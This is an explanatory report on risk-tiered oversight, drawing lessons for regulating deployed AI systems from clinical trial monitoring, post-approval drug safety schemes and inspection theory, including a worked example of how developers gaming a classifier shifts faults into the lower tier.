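# Matching Oversight to Risk Tier for Deployed AI Systems: Evidence from Clinical Trials and Drug Safety

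## Risk tiers and the oversight they set

In risk-tiered oversight, an authority, or a company checking its own work, sorts systems, sites or products into risk tiers and watches the riskier ones more closely. Each tier sets the oversight intensity, meaning how often someone checks, how deeply, and who does the checking. Lawmakers and developers have adopted the idea for AI systems in the past few years. Medicine has used it for longer, to monitor clinical trials and to track drugs once they are on the market, and researchers have studied how it performed there.

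Risk tiers are useful because checking takes money and skilled time, and risk is uneven. The first trial of a new compound can endanger patients in a way that a trial comparing stitches with staples for closing a surgical incision does not. Equal scrutiny for both either wastes effort on the stitches trial or leaves the compound trial under-watched. The usual answer is proportional oversight, which means more scrutiny for what someone judges riskier and less for the rest. But a tier is a forecast, because whoever assigns it does so before any harm has happened and with incomplete information. The tier may be wrong from the start, which is called misclassification, or the actual risk may change while the tier stays the same, which is called tier drift.

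Every such scheme, whether for drugs or software, has four steps. First, someone assigns a tier. The tier then determines the oversight. Next, inspectors, monitors or automated checks look for problems, and the harm they miss or find late is the detection gap. Finally, someone reclassifies the product, moving it up or down a tier based on what the checks found. A correct tier achieves little if the checks look at the wrong things or nobody acts on the findings. Lighter tiers also produce less information, so the hardest mistake to discover is placing a dangerous product in the lowest tier. One protection against this is minimum oversight, a set of checks that every product receives whatever its tier.

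### How sponsors monitor a clinical trial

A trial's sponsor is the company, university or hospital responsible for it. Doctors at the trial's sites, which are the participating hospitals and clinics, recruit patients, give the treatment and enter the results on forms for the sponsor. Monitoring is the sponsor's check on those sites, and it has to protect the participants and keep the results reliable. These are different jobs, because a site can copy every blood pressure reading correctly and still enrol patients whom the protocol (the trial's rulebook) excludes for their own safety.

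In on-site monitoring, the sponsor's representative visits the trial site. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance to sponsors, *Oversight of Clinical Investigations* (2013), a monitor can use the visit to find data entry errors and missing records, see whether staff know the protocol, and get a sense of how carefully the site works. Monitors on traditional visits spent much of their time on source data verification, which *An evaluation of risk-based monitoring in pragmatic trials* (Beever and Swaby, 2019) defines as comparing the data collected for a trial with the original source of the information. For example, a monitor finds a potassium level in a patient's medical record and checks that the trial form has the same number.

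In central monitoring, data managers and statisticians remotely check incoming data for missing values, outliers and patterns found at only one site. Some of these patterns are hard to notice from inside a single hospital. If a clinic's blood pressure readings vary too little or keep ending in the same digit, someone may be rounding carelessly or making them up, yet a monitor who visits and compares the forms with the records might well find that they match. But central monitors depend on what the sites send them and often cannot open the medical records.

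### From checking every record to checking by risk

For years, drug companies tried to verify all trial data through frequent visits to every site. The FDA reported in 2013 that in major efficacy trials they typically sent monitors every four to eight weeks, at least partly because they believed the agency preferred this approach. Academic and government groups monitored sites far less. Some cancer research networks visited a site once every two or three years, and regulators had relied on several large heart-attack trials whose organisers made no regular site visits.

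The FDA's guidance was partly meant to correct that belief. It recommended that a sponsor first identify the critical data and processes, such as informed consent, eligibility, and the endpoints (the outcomes that the trial measures). The sponsor then asks what could go wrong with each, how likely the error is, how much damage it would do, and how easily anyone would detect it, and only then writes a monitoring plan. The reasoning is that some errors affect a trial's result far more than others. A low rate of random mistakes in patients' ages will barely change the result, but a handful of errors in the endpoints can change it profoundly. For some trials, verifying the most critical data for a sample of patients and visits may therefore be enough.

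The FDA acknowledged that there were limited empirical data to support any monitoring method over another, including on-site visits, and it based its recommendations partly on its own experience with inspections and applications. Two studies comparing on-site monitoring with the alternatives were still running. Risk-based monitoring therefore began as an informed judgement about where effort was being wasted, and direct tests came later.

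The European Medicines Agency (EMA) took a similar position three months later, in its *Reflection paper on risk based quality management in clinical trials* (2013). It argued that existing practice was expensive, yet too many trials still had quality problems that sponsors could have avoided. It blamed, among other things, over-interpretation of the rules and the use of one monitoring model for every trial. The EMA gave more attention than the FDA to limits that a sponsor sets in advance. When a trial measures how the body absorbs a drug, a procedure due 60 minutes after the dose may have to happen within one to three minutes of that time. A routine blood pressure check for safety due at the same time may be just as valid 15 minutes early or late. Going outside such limits can act as a trigger, a preset signal that prompts extra scrutiny, as can long delays in entering data or reporting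 serious adverse events.

Both documents were advisory. The shared international standard is the guideline on Good Clinical Practice, E6, from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and the drug industry agree on technical requirements. The 1996 version allowed some flexibility, but sponsors could rely on central monitoring alone only in exceptional circumstances. A revision in November 2016, E6(R2), added risk-based quality management to the old text. ICH's regulatory members adopted a full rewrite, E6(R3), in January 2025, and it took effect in the EU that July. EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the current version, omits the exceptional-circumstances condition. Sponsors should fit their oversight to the trial's complexity and risks, and they may use central monitoring to reduce site visits or as the only method.

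They should also review periodically whether their controls still work, and change how often they monitor as they learn more. *Critical to Quality Assessment Methodology* (Trevett, Emerson and colleagues, 2026), written for a consortium of drug companies, describes the past ten years as a move from a fixed plan, executed the same way in every trial, to one that changes as a trial's risks change. This change goes with selective verification, because a sponsor that no longer verifies everything can set the wrong tier and needs some way to find out.

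### Two ways of classing a trial

Neither agency laid down a fixed set of tiers. Groups in Germany and Britain had already proposed some.

The German classes come from a project called ADAMON, short for risk-adapted monitoring. Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) set out the criteria in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*. Assessors compare the risk of the treatment with that of standard medical care, check a list of other indicators of risk to the patients and the results, and judge whether the trial's procedures are robust. Robust means that the procedures are simple and the primary endpoint is reliable and easy to assess.

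- **K3 (low risk):** the treatment is about as risky as standard care, no other risk indicator is present, and the procedures are robust.
- **K1 (high risk):** the treatment is markedly riskier than standard care, or it is riskier and other risk indicators are present as well.
- **K2 (intermediate risk):** everything else.

The rule errs towards caution for K3, the lowest-risk class, since a single unfavourable answer keeps a trial out of it. A trial's class then determines its on-site monitoring.

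| | K2, site with noticeable problems | K2, site without noticeable problems | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up visit | Required | Required | A meeting or written instructions can replace it |
| First monitoring visit | After the first one or two patients | After the first one or two patients | No early visit |
| Later visits | In general at least three a year | In general at least one a year | One per site in total |
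| Proof that patients exist and gave consent | All patients | All patients | All patients recruited by the time of the visit |
| Other key data | At least 50% of patients | At least 20% of patients | At least 20% of patients |
| Complete verification of the record | One patient from a random sample | One patient from a random sample | None |

In K2 trials, the monitor classifies each site after the first visit as having or not having noticeable problems, and repeats the assessment every year. Scrutiny therefore depends on the site's conduct as well as the trial's initial risk assessment. The check that patients exist and have consented is the minimum oversight, and applies even in the lowest class. In both K2 and K3 trials, problems that central monitors find can trigger additional visits. The risk-adapted plan for K1 trials is nearly as intensive as the traditional one, so Brosteanu and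 colleagues excluded K1 trials when they tested the scheme, and their results cover only intermediate-risk and low-risk trials.

Britain adapted the German idea in 2011. The Medical Research Council, the Department of Health and the medicines regulator, the MHRA, proposed three types of drug trial in *Risk-adapted approaches to the management of clinical trials of investigational medicinal product*. The risk is no higher than that of standard medical care in type A, somewhat higher in type B, and markedly higher in type C. A trial's type depends largely on how much is already known about the drug and whether it is licensed for the use in question. A trial of a familiar drug can still be badly run, so the regulator paired this classification with a separate assessment of the weak points in how each trial is conducted, a dual strategy explained in the MHRA's *Risk-Adapted Approach to clinical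 trials and Risk Assessments*.

Beever and Swaby surveyed the 49 registered trials units in the UK, and 19 of the 23 that replied used the three lettered risk types for drug trials. Nearly all the units also revisited their risk assessments while a drug trial was running, most commonly in response to a specific issue or event. Far fewer checked afterwards whether the monitoring had suited the trial. Four always did, nine sometimes did and ten never did. A unit that never checks has little way of learning that its tiers are wrong. The UK has since dropped the three types. The current *Clinical trials for medicines guidance on quality and risk proportionality* refers sponsors to the ICH principles, which UK regulations now adopt.

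Classing a trial by the drug's legal status remains common elsewhere, as does criticism of the practice. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) puts trials of authorised drugs, used as the label describes, in category A. Off-label use goes in B1 if published evidence or established practice supports it and in B2 if not, and unauthorised drugs go in C. Berdel, Dreyling and colleagues (2026), in *Academic treatment optimization studies in oncology and internal medicine*, point out that these categories need not match the risk that a trial adds. A small change to the dose of a well-understood cancer drug may be off-label and nearly harmless, while a use within the label can bring new dangers in a different treatment setting. They would measure each trial's added risk against normal clinical care. They run such trials and want lighter rules for them, but their point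 about the categories doesn't depend on that. The tier is supposed to track added risk, for which legal status is a proxy. Estimating that risk takes expert judgement, which is slower and easier to dispute than looking up a drug's legal status.

### Watching medicines after approval

Trials are too small and too short to reveal every harm, so monitoring continues after approval. This work, called pharmacovigilance, involves detecting, assessing and preventing harm from medicines. It relies mainly on spontaneous reports, in which a doctor, pharmacist or patient voluntarily tells the authorities about a suspected reaction. The EU's database held more than 14.5 million reports of suspected reactions by the end of 2018, according to Segec, Slattery and colleagues (2020), in *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?* Many reactions, including serious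 and fatal ones, still go unreported.

The EU keeps a list of medicines under additional monitoring to get more reports of suspected side effects where they matter most. Their product information carries an inverted black triangle and a sentence explaining it. The list includes new active substances, new biological medicines, medicines that regulators authorised conditionally or in exceptional circumstances, and medicines whose makers must carry out a safety study after approval. A medicine stays on the list for five years, or until the EMA's safety committee removes it. The list had 342 medicines at the end of 2019. For new products, the triangle reflects limited experience with the drug more than known danger. A new drug gets one even if nobody suspects a problem, while an old drug with well-known serious side effects may have none. The triangle is meant to prompt reports and doesn't restrict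 use of the medicine. Segec and colleagues found only limited evidence that it increases reporting.

The risk management plan is a more detailed instrument, which a company must submit with its first application to market a medicine in the EU. *Risk Management Plans* (Esslinger, Quinn and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan in three parts, which list the safety concerns, set out how the company will study them, and cover the measures to reduce them. A safety concern can be an identified risk, where there is adequate evidence that the drug causes the harm; a potential risk, where there are grounds for suspicion but no confirmation; or missing information, such as the effects of long-term use.

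These labels can change, and EU guidance has explicitly covered how since 2017. A potential risk becomes an identified one when the evidence of causation grows stronger. A company can propose removing a potential risk when the evidence points the other way, or when it can no longer reasonably expect to learn more from further study, so a concern can leave the plan unresolved. Esslinger and colleagues, writing about their experience at the drug maker Janssen, report that the new guidance led to substantially fewer listed concerns for most of its products, and that EU authorities agreed to the changes with few exceptions. Some of the removals were overdue, because older plans often listed concerns that needed no action, but the manufacturer initiated the reclassification.

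In the United States, the FDA can go further and control how a drug reaches patients. Since 2007 it has had the power to require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy, or REMS, when it decides that ordinary labelling is not enough to ensure that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. A light REMS may consist of a leaflet for patients or a plan for informing doctors. Stricter programmes may require prescribers or pharmacies to be certified, or patients to enrol in a register or take a test before they receive the drug. For example, patients who could become pregnant need a negative pregnancy test before a pharmacy may dispense isotretinoin, an acne medicine that causes severe birth defects. For most brand-name drugs with a REMS, the manufacturer must assess how the programme is working by 18 months, by three years and in the seventh year, and the FDA can tighten, loosen or end the programme.

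### AI tiers and the limits of the medical comparison

AI schemes assign risk tiers mainly by use, capability or training compute. The EU's AI Act, for example, treats software that screens job applicants as high-risk because of its use. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI set capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards, for instance when a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon. The EU also uses training compute, the amount of calculation that went into making a model, to identify the general-purpose models it presumes carry the widest risks. Like a drug's legal status, compute is fairly easy for a regulator to verify and is an indirect guide to harm.

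The largest limit of the comparison with medicine is that a drug's compound stays the same after the trials, while an AI model may change. Doctors may prescribe a drug to new kinds of patients, and knowledge about it grows, but the tablets on sale contain the compound that trial patients took. That makes it reasonable to take a drug off a watch list after five uneventful years. An AI model's developer can update it, a customer can connect it to a web browser or a payment system, and users can give it tasks that nobody tested. After a change of that kind, the earlier evidence comes from a partly different system, so a record without incidents is weaker evidence of safety.

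Harm from AI systems is also harder to count than harm from drugs. A drug reaction happens to someone who took the drug, usually with a doctor who can suspect the cause, and sales figures roughly show how many people were exposed. An AI system can hurt people who never used it, such as a rejected job applicant or a fraud victim, and they may not know that a model was involved. A regulator can order a medicine off the market, but a developer who has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies.

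In some respects, a deployed AI system is more like a trial site than a drug. Staff leave, recruitment speeds up, and the sponsor rewrites the protocol mid-trial, so a site that was low-risk in January may not be by June. Ten of the units in Beever and Swaby's survey therefore revisited a drug trial's risk assessment after every protocol amendment. This works because an amendment is a formal, dated document. Applying the same rule to AI would first require deciding which updates, new tools and new uses count as amendments.

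## What inspection theory says about dividing scrutiny

An inspection used on one site is not available for another. If inspection doesn't change how firms behave, the inspector can simply calculate the best division of scrutiny. If firms adjust to inspection, the inspector still needs that calculation but must also consider what firms in each tier are tempted to do.

### Where the next check does most good

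The basic rule is to spend the next check where it prevents the most expected harm. For a single system or site, that is roughly:

*probability of a serious fault × harm the fault would do × extra chance of finding it*

The last factor is the chance that this check finds a fault earlier checks missed. The rule assumes that someone repairs what the check finds. If some checks cost more than others, the inspector should compare them by the harm prevented per pound.

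Risk scores usually combine the first two factors and leave out the third, which is why following the rule is different from checking the riskiest group most. *Really responsive risk-based regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) illustrates a closely related point with two invented companies. Scatterco presents 90 units of risk and Millco 80. Millco has one site and organised managers who take advice, so £5,000 of enforcement reduces its risk to 20. Scatterco has many sites and disorganised managers who don't take advice, so the same money reduces its risk only to 70. A regulator who spends the £5,000 on Scatterco because it is riskier removes 20 units of risk, when spending it on Millco would have removed 60.

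Black and Baldwin would score a firm's responsiveness separately from its risk, because a regulator that marks resistant firms as riskier spends its money where it achieves least, and one that marks them as less risky rewards resistance. They also concede that regulators often cannot estimate how much risk a visit will remove. Such estimates may be possible for common workplace injuries, where there are plenty of similar cases to learn from, but they are very hard to make for rare and unusual failures, which include some of the gravest harms that people fear from AI.

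The harm term depends on a value judgment. Someone has to decide how many unfairly rejected job applicants weigh as much as one death, and inspection data cannot settle that. Baldwin and Black (2016) argue in *Driving Priorities in Risk-based Regulation* that choosing which risks to put first is unavoidably a normative and political decision.

### An example with 1,000 systems

Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 AI systems. Of these, 100 are high-risk, and 20% of them have a serious fault. The other 900 are low-risk, and 1% of them do. That makes 20 seriously faulty systems in the first group and nine in the second, or 29 altogether.

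The regulator cannot see which systems are high-risk, so it uses a classifier, such as a questionnaire or a list of uses in a statute. The classifier catches 80% of the high-risk systems and wrongly flags 10% of the low-risk ones. The upper tier therefore holds 170 systems, 80 high-risk and 90 low-risk, with 16.9 faults among them. If a check has an 80% chance of finding each fault, checking the whole upper tier finds about 13.5 faults. Checking 170 systems at random would find about four, so sorting the systems more than triples the number of faults found, even though the classifier makes many mistakes.

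Yet 12.1 faults, or 42% of the total, are in the lower tier. Only four of them are in high-risk systems that the classifier missed. The other 8.1 are in correctly classified low-risk systems, because even at a 1% fault rate there are very many of these systems. A perfect classifier would still leave nine faults in the lower tier, so better sorting alone cannot close the detection gap.

Now suppose developers learn which features the classifier uses and reword their descriptions, so that 60 of the 100 high-risk systems end up in the lower tier instead of 20. The number 60 is invented, and the extent to which real firms reword their descriptions would have to be measured.

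| | Before gaming | After gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in the upper tier | 170 | 130 |
| Faults in the upper tier | 16.9 | 8.9 |
| Faults found by checking all of the upper tier | 13.5 | 7.1 |
| Systems in the lower tier | 830 | 870 |
| Faults in the lower tier | 12.1 (42%) | 20.1 (69%) |
| Fault rate in the lower tier | 1.5% | 2.3% |

A regulator that looks only at the upper tier sees fewer high-risk systems and about half as many faults, and could easily mistake this for progress even though no system has become safer.

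The example also shows when the rule favours the lower tier. Before gaming, 100 first checks find about eight faults in the upper tier and 1.2 in the lower tier, so the upper tier should come first. A second round in the upper tier finds about 1.7 faults per 100 checks, assuming it doesn't miss the same ones again, and a third finds fewer than 0.4, so the regulator would do better to switch to the lower tier after the second round. If the second round uses the same method and misses the same faults, the regulator should switch after the first. If a typical fault in the lower tier did seven times as much damage as one in the upper tier, even the first checks would be worth about the same in either tier.

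### What random checks can reveal

Suppose the regulator moves 40 of its 170 checks from the upper tier to randomly chosen systems in the lower one. Before accounting for gaming, it misses about 3.2 faults it would have found in the upper tier and finds about 0.5 in the lower. By fault count alone, this is a bad trade. The argument for it is that the regulator otherwise learns nothing about the 830 systems in the lower tier, including whether they belong there.

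Black and Baldwin call the danger "model myopia", in which officials become committed to a set of risk indicators drawn from past experience and stop noticing anything else. Comparing risk scores from one year to the next doesn't help much, since it tests the model only against risks it already includes. The Hampton Review, a 2005 report to the British government, urged regulators to inspect according to risk, but always to carry out a few random inspections as well to test their risk assessments. Black and Baldwin add that inspectors on a random visit have to look beyond the usual framework, or they will miss the same things at a new site.

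Another test is to compare old assessments with what happened later. According to Black and Baldwin, some regulators that did this found that their supervisors had routinely overrated the quality of firms' management and controls by about 30%.

Random checks have a serious statistical weakness, however, because it takes many of them to show that faults are rare. By the rule of three, if *n* independent random checks find no faults, the inspector can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3/*n*. This bound comes from the chance of *n* clean checks in a row. If the true rate is *p*, that chance is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−*pn*</sup> when *p* is small, and it falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3.

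Forty clean checks therefore show only that the fault rate is below about 7.5%. In the example, gaming raises the lower tier's fault rate from 1.5% to 2.3%, both far below that bound. The bound also applies only if checks catch every fault. If they miss one in five, it rises to about 9.4%. The chance that all 40 checks come back clean is 63% before gaming and 47% after it, so the regulator can learn almost nothing from a clean result about whether gaming has taken place. Even checking the entire lower tier would find about 10 faults on average before gaming and 16 after, and a gap of that size could occasionally arise by chance.

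A small random sample does better against gross errors. If 10% of the systems in the lower tier had serious faults, 40 checks would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. The regulator can also get much more from the same 40 checks by recording whether each system is in the right tier, which is easier to judge than whether it has a serious fault. Gaming raises the share of high-risk systems in the lower tier from 2.4% to 6.9%. If inspectors can recognise a high-risk system when they examine it closely, the chance that 40 checks find no high-risk systems falls from 38% to 6%.

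### When firms respond to inspection

In the simplest economic model of enforcement, a firm weighs the cost of compliance against the expected penalty, which is the chance of inspection multiplied by the fine. Enforcement is rarely this simple in practice. *Making Things Stick* (Heyes, 1998), a survey of research on environmental enforcement, identifies poor information, limits on penalties and firms' efforts at evasion as likely to make agencies' work harder.

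Even the simple model can justify unequal scrutiny of identical firms. Suppose compliance costs each firm 20, the fine is 100, and the agency can inspect 10% of firms. If it spreads its visits evenly, the expected fine is 10 and nobody complies. If it picks 40% of the firms at random, tells them, and makes all its visits there, each of them faces a 25% chance of inspection and an expected fine of 25. Those firms comply without any extra visits. A random crackdown like this works only if firms know whether they are targets and all change their behaviour at about the same chance of inspection. If their costs vary widely, so that compliance rises steadily with the chance of inspection, concentrating the visits may gain nothing. The crackdown also fails if a firm can move the offending activity to a branch that isn't targeted.

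The simple model cannot explain why many firms comply even where inspections are rare and fines are small. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Harrington, 1988) offers an explanation based on a firm's record. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) sets out Harrington's model and tests it in a laboratory.

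Harrington divides firms into two groups. The agency inspects the light group rarely and fines violators there only a little, while the heavy group faces more inspections and larger fines. A firm caught violating in the light group moves to the heavy one. A firm that passes an inspection in the heavy group has some chance of moving back. Each firm then picks the policy that costs it least over the long run:

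- If compliance is cheap, the firm always complies.
- If compliance is very expensive, it never does.
- If the cost is in between, the firm violates while it is in the light group and complies in the heavy group in order to get out.

In this model, firms with intermediate compliance costs violate the rules in the light group and comply in the heavy group to get back to the light one. In the experiment, the chance of inspection was 20% in the light group and 50% in the heavy group, and the fines were 50 and 300. The expected fine in the heavy group was therefore 150 a round. Under the simple model, a firm with a compliance cost of 200 would risk the fine. But if a clean inspection gives it a 90% chance of returning to the light group, where it can stop paying for compliance, Harrington's equations imply that complying is worthwhile at any cost up to about 350. Economists call this extra incentive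 "leverage".

Firms in the light group have no such incentive. As in the simple model, a firm there complies only if its cost is below 10, which is the 20% chance of inspection multiplied by the fine of 50. The threat of a transfer adds nothing, because at worst a firm in the middle range would have to comply for a while. An agency that wants compliance in its lighter tier therefore has to rely on that tier's own checks and penalties.

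The agency also has to decide how easily firms can leave the heavy group, and neither easy nor hard release is better for every firm. If a clean inspection brings only a 10% chance of release, the highest cost at which compliance is worthwhile drops from about 350 to about 170, and firms with higher costs stop trying to comply. Firms with lower costs stay in the heavy group much longer. A firm with a cost of 100, for example, spends about 69% of its time violating in the light group when release is easy, and 20% when it is hard.

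Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students play the part of firms for real money. When complying cost 200, Harrington's model predicted that students in the heavy group would always comply if release was easy and never comply if it was hard. They violated 37% of the time when release was easy and 49% when it was hard. Students in the light group violated nearly 90% of the time under both settings. Behavior shifted in the direction the model predicts, but much less sharply. Cason and Gangadharan suggest that this is because people make mistakes more often when the mistakes lose them less money. Results from undergraduates in a 45-minute session may not apply to a company's compliance department, though an earlier experiment with different instructions gave similar results.

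Field evidence is thinner because researchers cannot see what uninspected firms do. Cason and Gangadharan cite one study in which American pulp and paper mills were inspected more often for three to six months after a violation, and another in which inspections of Canadian petroleum storage sites only slightly deterred later violations.

The model makes the strong assumptions that an inspection always reveals whether a firm complies, and that firms know the odds and plan ahead. In a reconsideration of Harrington's paper, Raymond (1999) points out that the results also depend heavily on firms being identical and the agency knowing their costs, and may not hold otherwise. An agency that misjudges the costs can set the conditions of release so that complying isn't worth the trouble. *Regulatory dealing* offers a rival explanation of the original puzzle, which is that an agency may overlook some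 violations in return for better compliance elsewhere.

Two variations on the model matter for designing tiers. Joseph Greenberg added a third group for habitual offenders, which firms can never leave. As Cason and Gangadharan explain, this can cut violations dramatically if inspectors make no mistakes. But if they sometimes record a violation by a firm that has complied, every firm eventually lands in the third group and the agency has to inspect all of them every time, so a strict tier needs to give firms a way out. In Lana Friesen's scheme, which is closer to a random crackdown, the agency never inspects the light group and moves firms into the heavy group at random, whatever their conduct. In a laboratory comparison, her scheme needed slightly fewer inspections than Harrington's. But it gives the agency no information about the light group, which is a drawback if the agency isn't sure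 it has the tiers right.

The German rules for K2 trials resemble Harrington's model in that a site's conduct affects how often monitors visit it. But the doctors who run a site may care more about their patients and reputation than about avoiding visits, so they may not behave like the firms in his model.

### Different ways of being low-risk

Lower tiers are usually large, and regulators tend to treat everything in them alike. In *When risk-based regulation aims low*, Black and Baldwin (2012) argue against this, drawing on a project for the environmental regulators of England and Wales, Scotland, Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland.

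Inspection theory separates activities that could not do intolerable harm from those that could but are well controlled. The second kind has a low net risk only while the controls last. A large pig farm with excellent managers might be an example. Among AI systems, a tool that sorts holiday photos is probably low-risk in itself, while a powerful model that refuses dangerous requests may be low-risk only because of its safeguards. Both could sit in the same tier, but a change of management or a weakened filter matters only for activities that depend on controls.

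Black and Baldwin also ask whether a risk is likely to change or accumulate before the next review. A farm that lets a little effluent into a river does hardly any damage, but thousands of farms doing the same can ruin the river. A regulator that scores each farm separately will miss the combined damage. The 1,000-system example has the same limitation, because it counts faults one at a time. If many systems in the lower tier use the same underlying model, they may share a fault, and finding it once could be worth far more than finding a fault in a single system.

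They surveyed more than 100 field officers at the four regulators. With some exceptions, the agencies monitored low-risk sites with the same methods they used elsewhere, only less often or less thoroughly. The officers thought their agencies were generally good at noticing changes in risk, but many also said that this was very hard and that they often noticed because someone complained. Complaints help with obvious problems, such as a river turning purple, but are much less useful for pollution that spreads slowly from many places.

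Black and Baldwin recommend choosing the method of oversight by the kind of risk and by the firm's willingness and ability to comply. Self-certification may suit a willing and capable firm, while random inspections or outcome measurements, such as downstream water samples, are better at detecting change. In one scheme they describe, the Environment Agency cut its own visits to certain pig and poultry farms from twice a year to once every three years, while a private assurance company inspected the farms annually and sent in the results. Officials said the scheme was working well, but it had begun only in 2010, and their opinion is weak evidence. LSE, the university behind the research, reports in *Making waste treatment safer business* that British agencies later used the framework for small sewage discharges, petrol stations and dry cleaners. This shows that agencies found the framework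 usable, but not that they missed less pollution by using it.

However, Black and Baldwin cite research in which longer gaps between inspections made little or no difference to how quickly compliance decayed. If that holds widely, regulators can make fewer routine visits to low-risk sites with little loss of compliance, and the case for minimum oversight rests more on finding sites placed in the wrong tier than on keeping firms compliant.

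Misclassification can also begin inside the regulator. Where firms in higher tiers pay higher fees, the agency has a financial reason to put more firms there. Departments may exaggerate the risks they oversee to win staff. An agency may also label only as many risks "high" as it has staff to handle, in which case the boundary of the top tier depends on the agency's budget and can move even when the risks haven't changed.

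### A Bayesian rule for visiting trial sites

Trial sponsors face a version of this allocation problem when they decide which hospitals to visit. Central monitors often use thresholds on indicators such as the share of patients who leave a trial early, but the reasons for a particular threshold are often unclear. *Determining the extent and frequency of on-site monitoring* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to calculate the threshold.

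The sponsor first estimates the indicator's value at a high-risk site and at a low-risk one, say 30% and 10% of patients leaving early. It also states how common it believes each sort of site to be. The method then finds the boundary that leads to the fewest wrong classifications. For a yes-or-no indicator like this one, with *h* and *l* as the high and low rates and *n* patients at the site, the boundary is:

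*[ln((1 − l)/(1 − h)) + (1/n) × ln(P<sub>low</sub>/P<sub>high</sub>)] ÷ ln(h(1 − l)/(l(1 − h)))*

*P*<sub>low</sub> and *P*<sub>high</sub> are the sponsor's prior probabilities, its beliefs before it sees the site's data. If both are 50%, the boundary is 18.6%, a little below the midpoint of 20%. At a site with 20 patients, the sponsor would send a monitor once four had left. If it believes that 70% of sites are low-risk, the boundary rises to 21.8%, and the sponsor would wait until five had left. At larger sites, the prior matters less relative to the site's own data because it is divided by *n*.

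With three risk levels there are two boundaries. A visit is required at the highest level, recommended at the middle level if the budget allows, and unnecessary for now at the lowest. The sponsor repeats the comparison at each central review, so a site's visits become more or less frequent as its data change.

In most simulations by Xie and colleagues, a single indicator classified sites correctly 60% to 70% of the time. Accuracy improved with more patients and more indicators, reaching 80% in one case with three indicators and 15 patients. They also applied the method to a random third of the 151 sites in a real colorectal cancer trial. With a prior of 70% low-risk sites, it flagged two sites for high dropout. An existing statistical method flagged the same two, though this agreement doesn't establish that they were badly run.

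Xie and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the results depend on the sponsor's estimates of *h* and *l*. Combining several indicators also requires them to be independent, which they may not be in practice. For example, a patient who drops out early has less time to report a side effect. Xie and colleagues also suggest that a sponsor can adjust the prior to reflect how many sites it wants to visit. This is convenient, but it mixes the sponsor's beliefs about the sites with its budget preferences, and a later reviewer would struggle to separate them.

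The method also departs from the expected-harm rule because it minimises the number of errors, counting a wasted trip to a good hospital as much as a failure to visit a bad one. Sponsors could correct this by weighting the two errors. If missing a bad hospital does ten times as much harm as a wasted visit, they would multiply *P*<sub>high</sub> by ten in the formula. With the 70% prior and 20 patients, this lowers the boundary from 21.8% to 13.2%, so the sponsor would send a monitor after three patients had left instead of five.

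## Trials that compared lighter and heavier monitoring

A sponsor that visits its trial sites half as often saves money immediately but may leave more violations uncorrected. Researchers have measured this effect by randomly assigning sites to lighter or heavier monitoring and counting the violations, though the results depend a good deal on who does the counting.

### The ADAMON trial

ADAMON, the German project behind the K1 to K3 risk classes, ran the larger of two trials of tiered monitoring. Brosteanu and colleagues recruited 11 academic trials, eight in the intermediate-risk class K2 and three in the low-risk class K3, on conditions including leukaemia, septic shock and broken wrists. They randomly assigned 104 sites to extensive monitoring and 109 to the lighter, risk-adapted plan. They randomised whole sites because a monitor who finds a mistake retrains the staff, which affects every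 patient there.

At the heavily monitored sites, monitors confirmed that each patient existed and had consented, and compared all the trial data with the medical records. At the other sites they still checked consent, but verified most of the remaining data only for a sample of patients. With this lighter monitoring, K2 sites averaged 3.7 visits instead of 5.7, and K3 sites about one instead of 4.9. Heavy monitoring took 2.7 times as many hours on site.

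Towards the end of each trial, outside auditors spent 523 working days on the files of 1,618 patients at 156 sites, without knowing which plan a site had followed. They looked for major violations in five areas and ignored any that the site had already corrected. The audit therefore measured the violations that remained after monitoring, using the same method in both arms. The monitors' own reports could not have provided this comparison, because monitors who check more records report more errors. Monitors reported problems in 62% of all patients under the extensive plan and 33% under the lighter one. Among patients whose records they checked, the figures were 62% and 64%.

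ADAMON was a non-inferiority trial, meaning that the researchers decided beforehand how much worse lighter monitoring could be and still be acceptable. This limit is called the margin. Lighter monitoring passes only if the whole confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, stays on the acceptable side of the margin. In an ordinary trial, which tests whether two methods differ, finding no difference could mean that the methods are equally good or that the trial was too small to tell them apart.

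Brosteanu and colleagues set the margin at 0.60 on the logit scale (the natural logarithm of the odds). If 7% of patients had a major violation under extensive monitoring, this margin would allow about 12% under the lighter plan. The estimated difference was −0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.40 to 0.33, where negative numbers mean fewer violations under lighter monitoring. The lighter plan met the margin because the whole interval was below 0.60, and it used less than half the monitoring resources.

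The margin of 0.60 on the logit scale was more generous than it looks, because a fixed step on that scale means a larger absolute difference when violations are common. The researchers had expected major violations in 5% to 10% of patients, but the auditors found them in 62%. Starting from 60%, an increase of 0.60 leads to 73%, which few sponsors would accept as equivalent. But the upper end of the interval was only 0.33, so extensive monitoring could have lowered the share of patients with a major violation by at most about eight percentage points.

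### Violations under both plans

The share of patients with at least one major violation ranged from 18% in one trial to 99% (67 of 68 patients) in another. The differences between trials were far larger than any effect of monitoring.

| Area | Patients with a major violation, extensive monitoring | Patients with a major violation, lighter monitoring | Most common problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 16.2% | 13.8% | Patient's signature undated, dated late or dated by someone else |
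| Patient selection | 22.0% | 19.1% | Eligibility tests missing, late or out of range |
| Treatment | 27.8% | 22.6% | Staff ignored a rule for changing the treatment |
| Endpoints | 29.7% | 22.7% | Endpoint measured inadequately |
| Reporting of serious adverse events | 18.4% | 18.1% | Event reported late |

The raw percentages, which slightly favor the lighter plan in every row, are misleading because one trial with relatively few violations supplied about a quarter of the lightly monitored patients but only 14% of the heavily monitored ones. The estimate of −0.04 avoids this problem by comparing sites within each trial.

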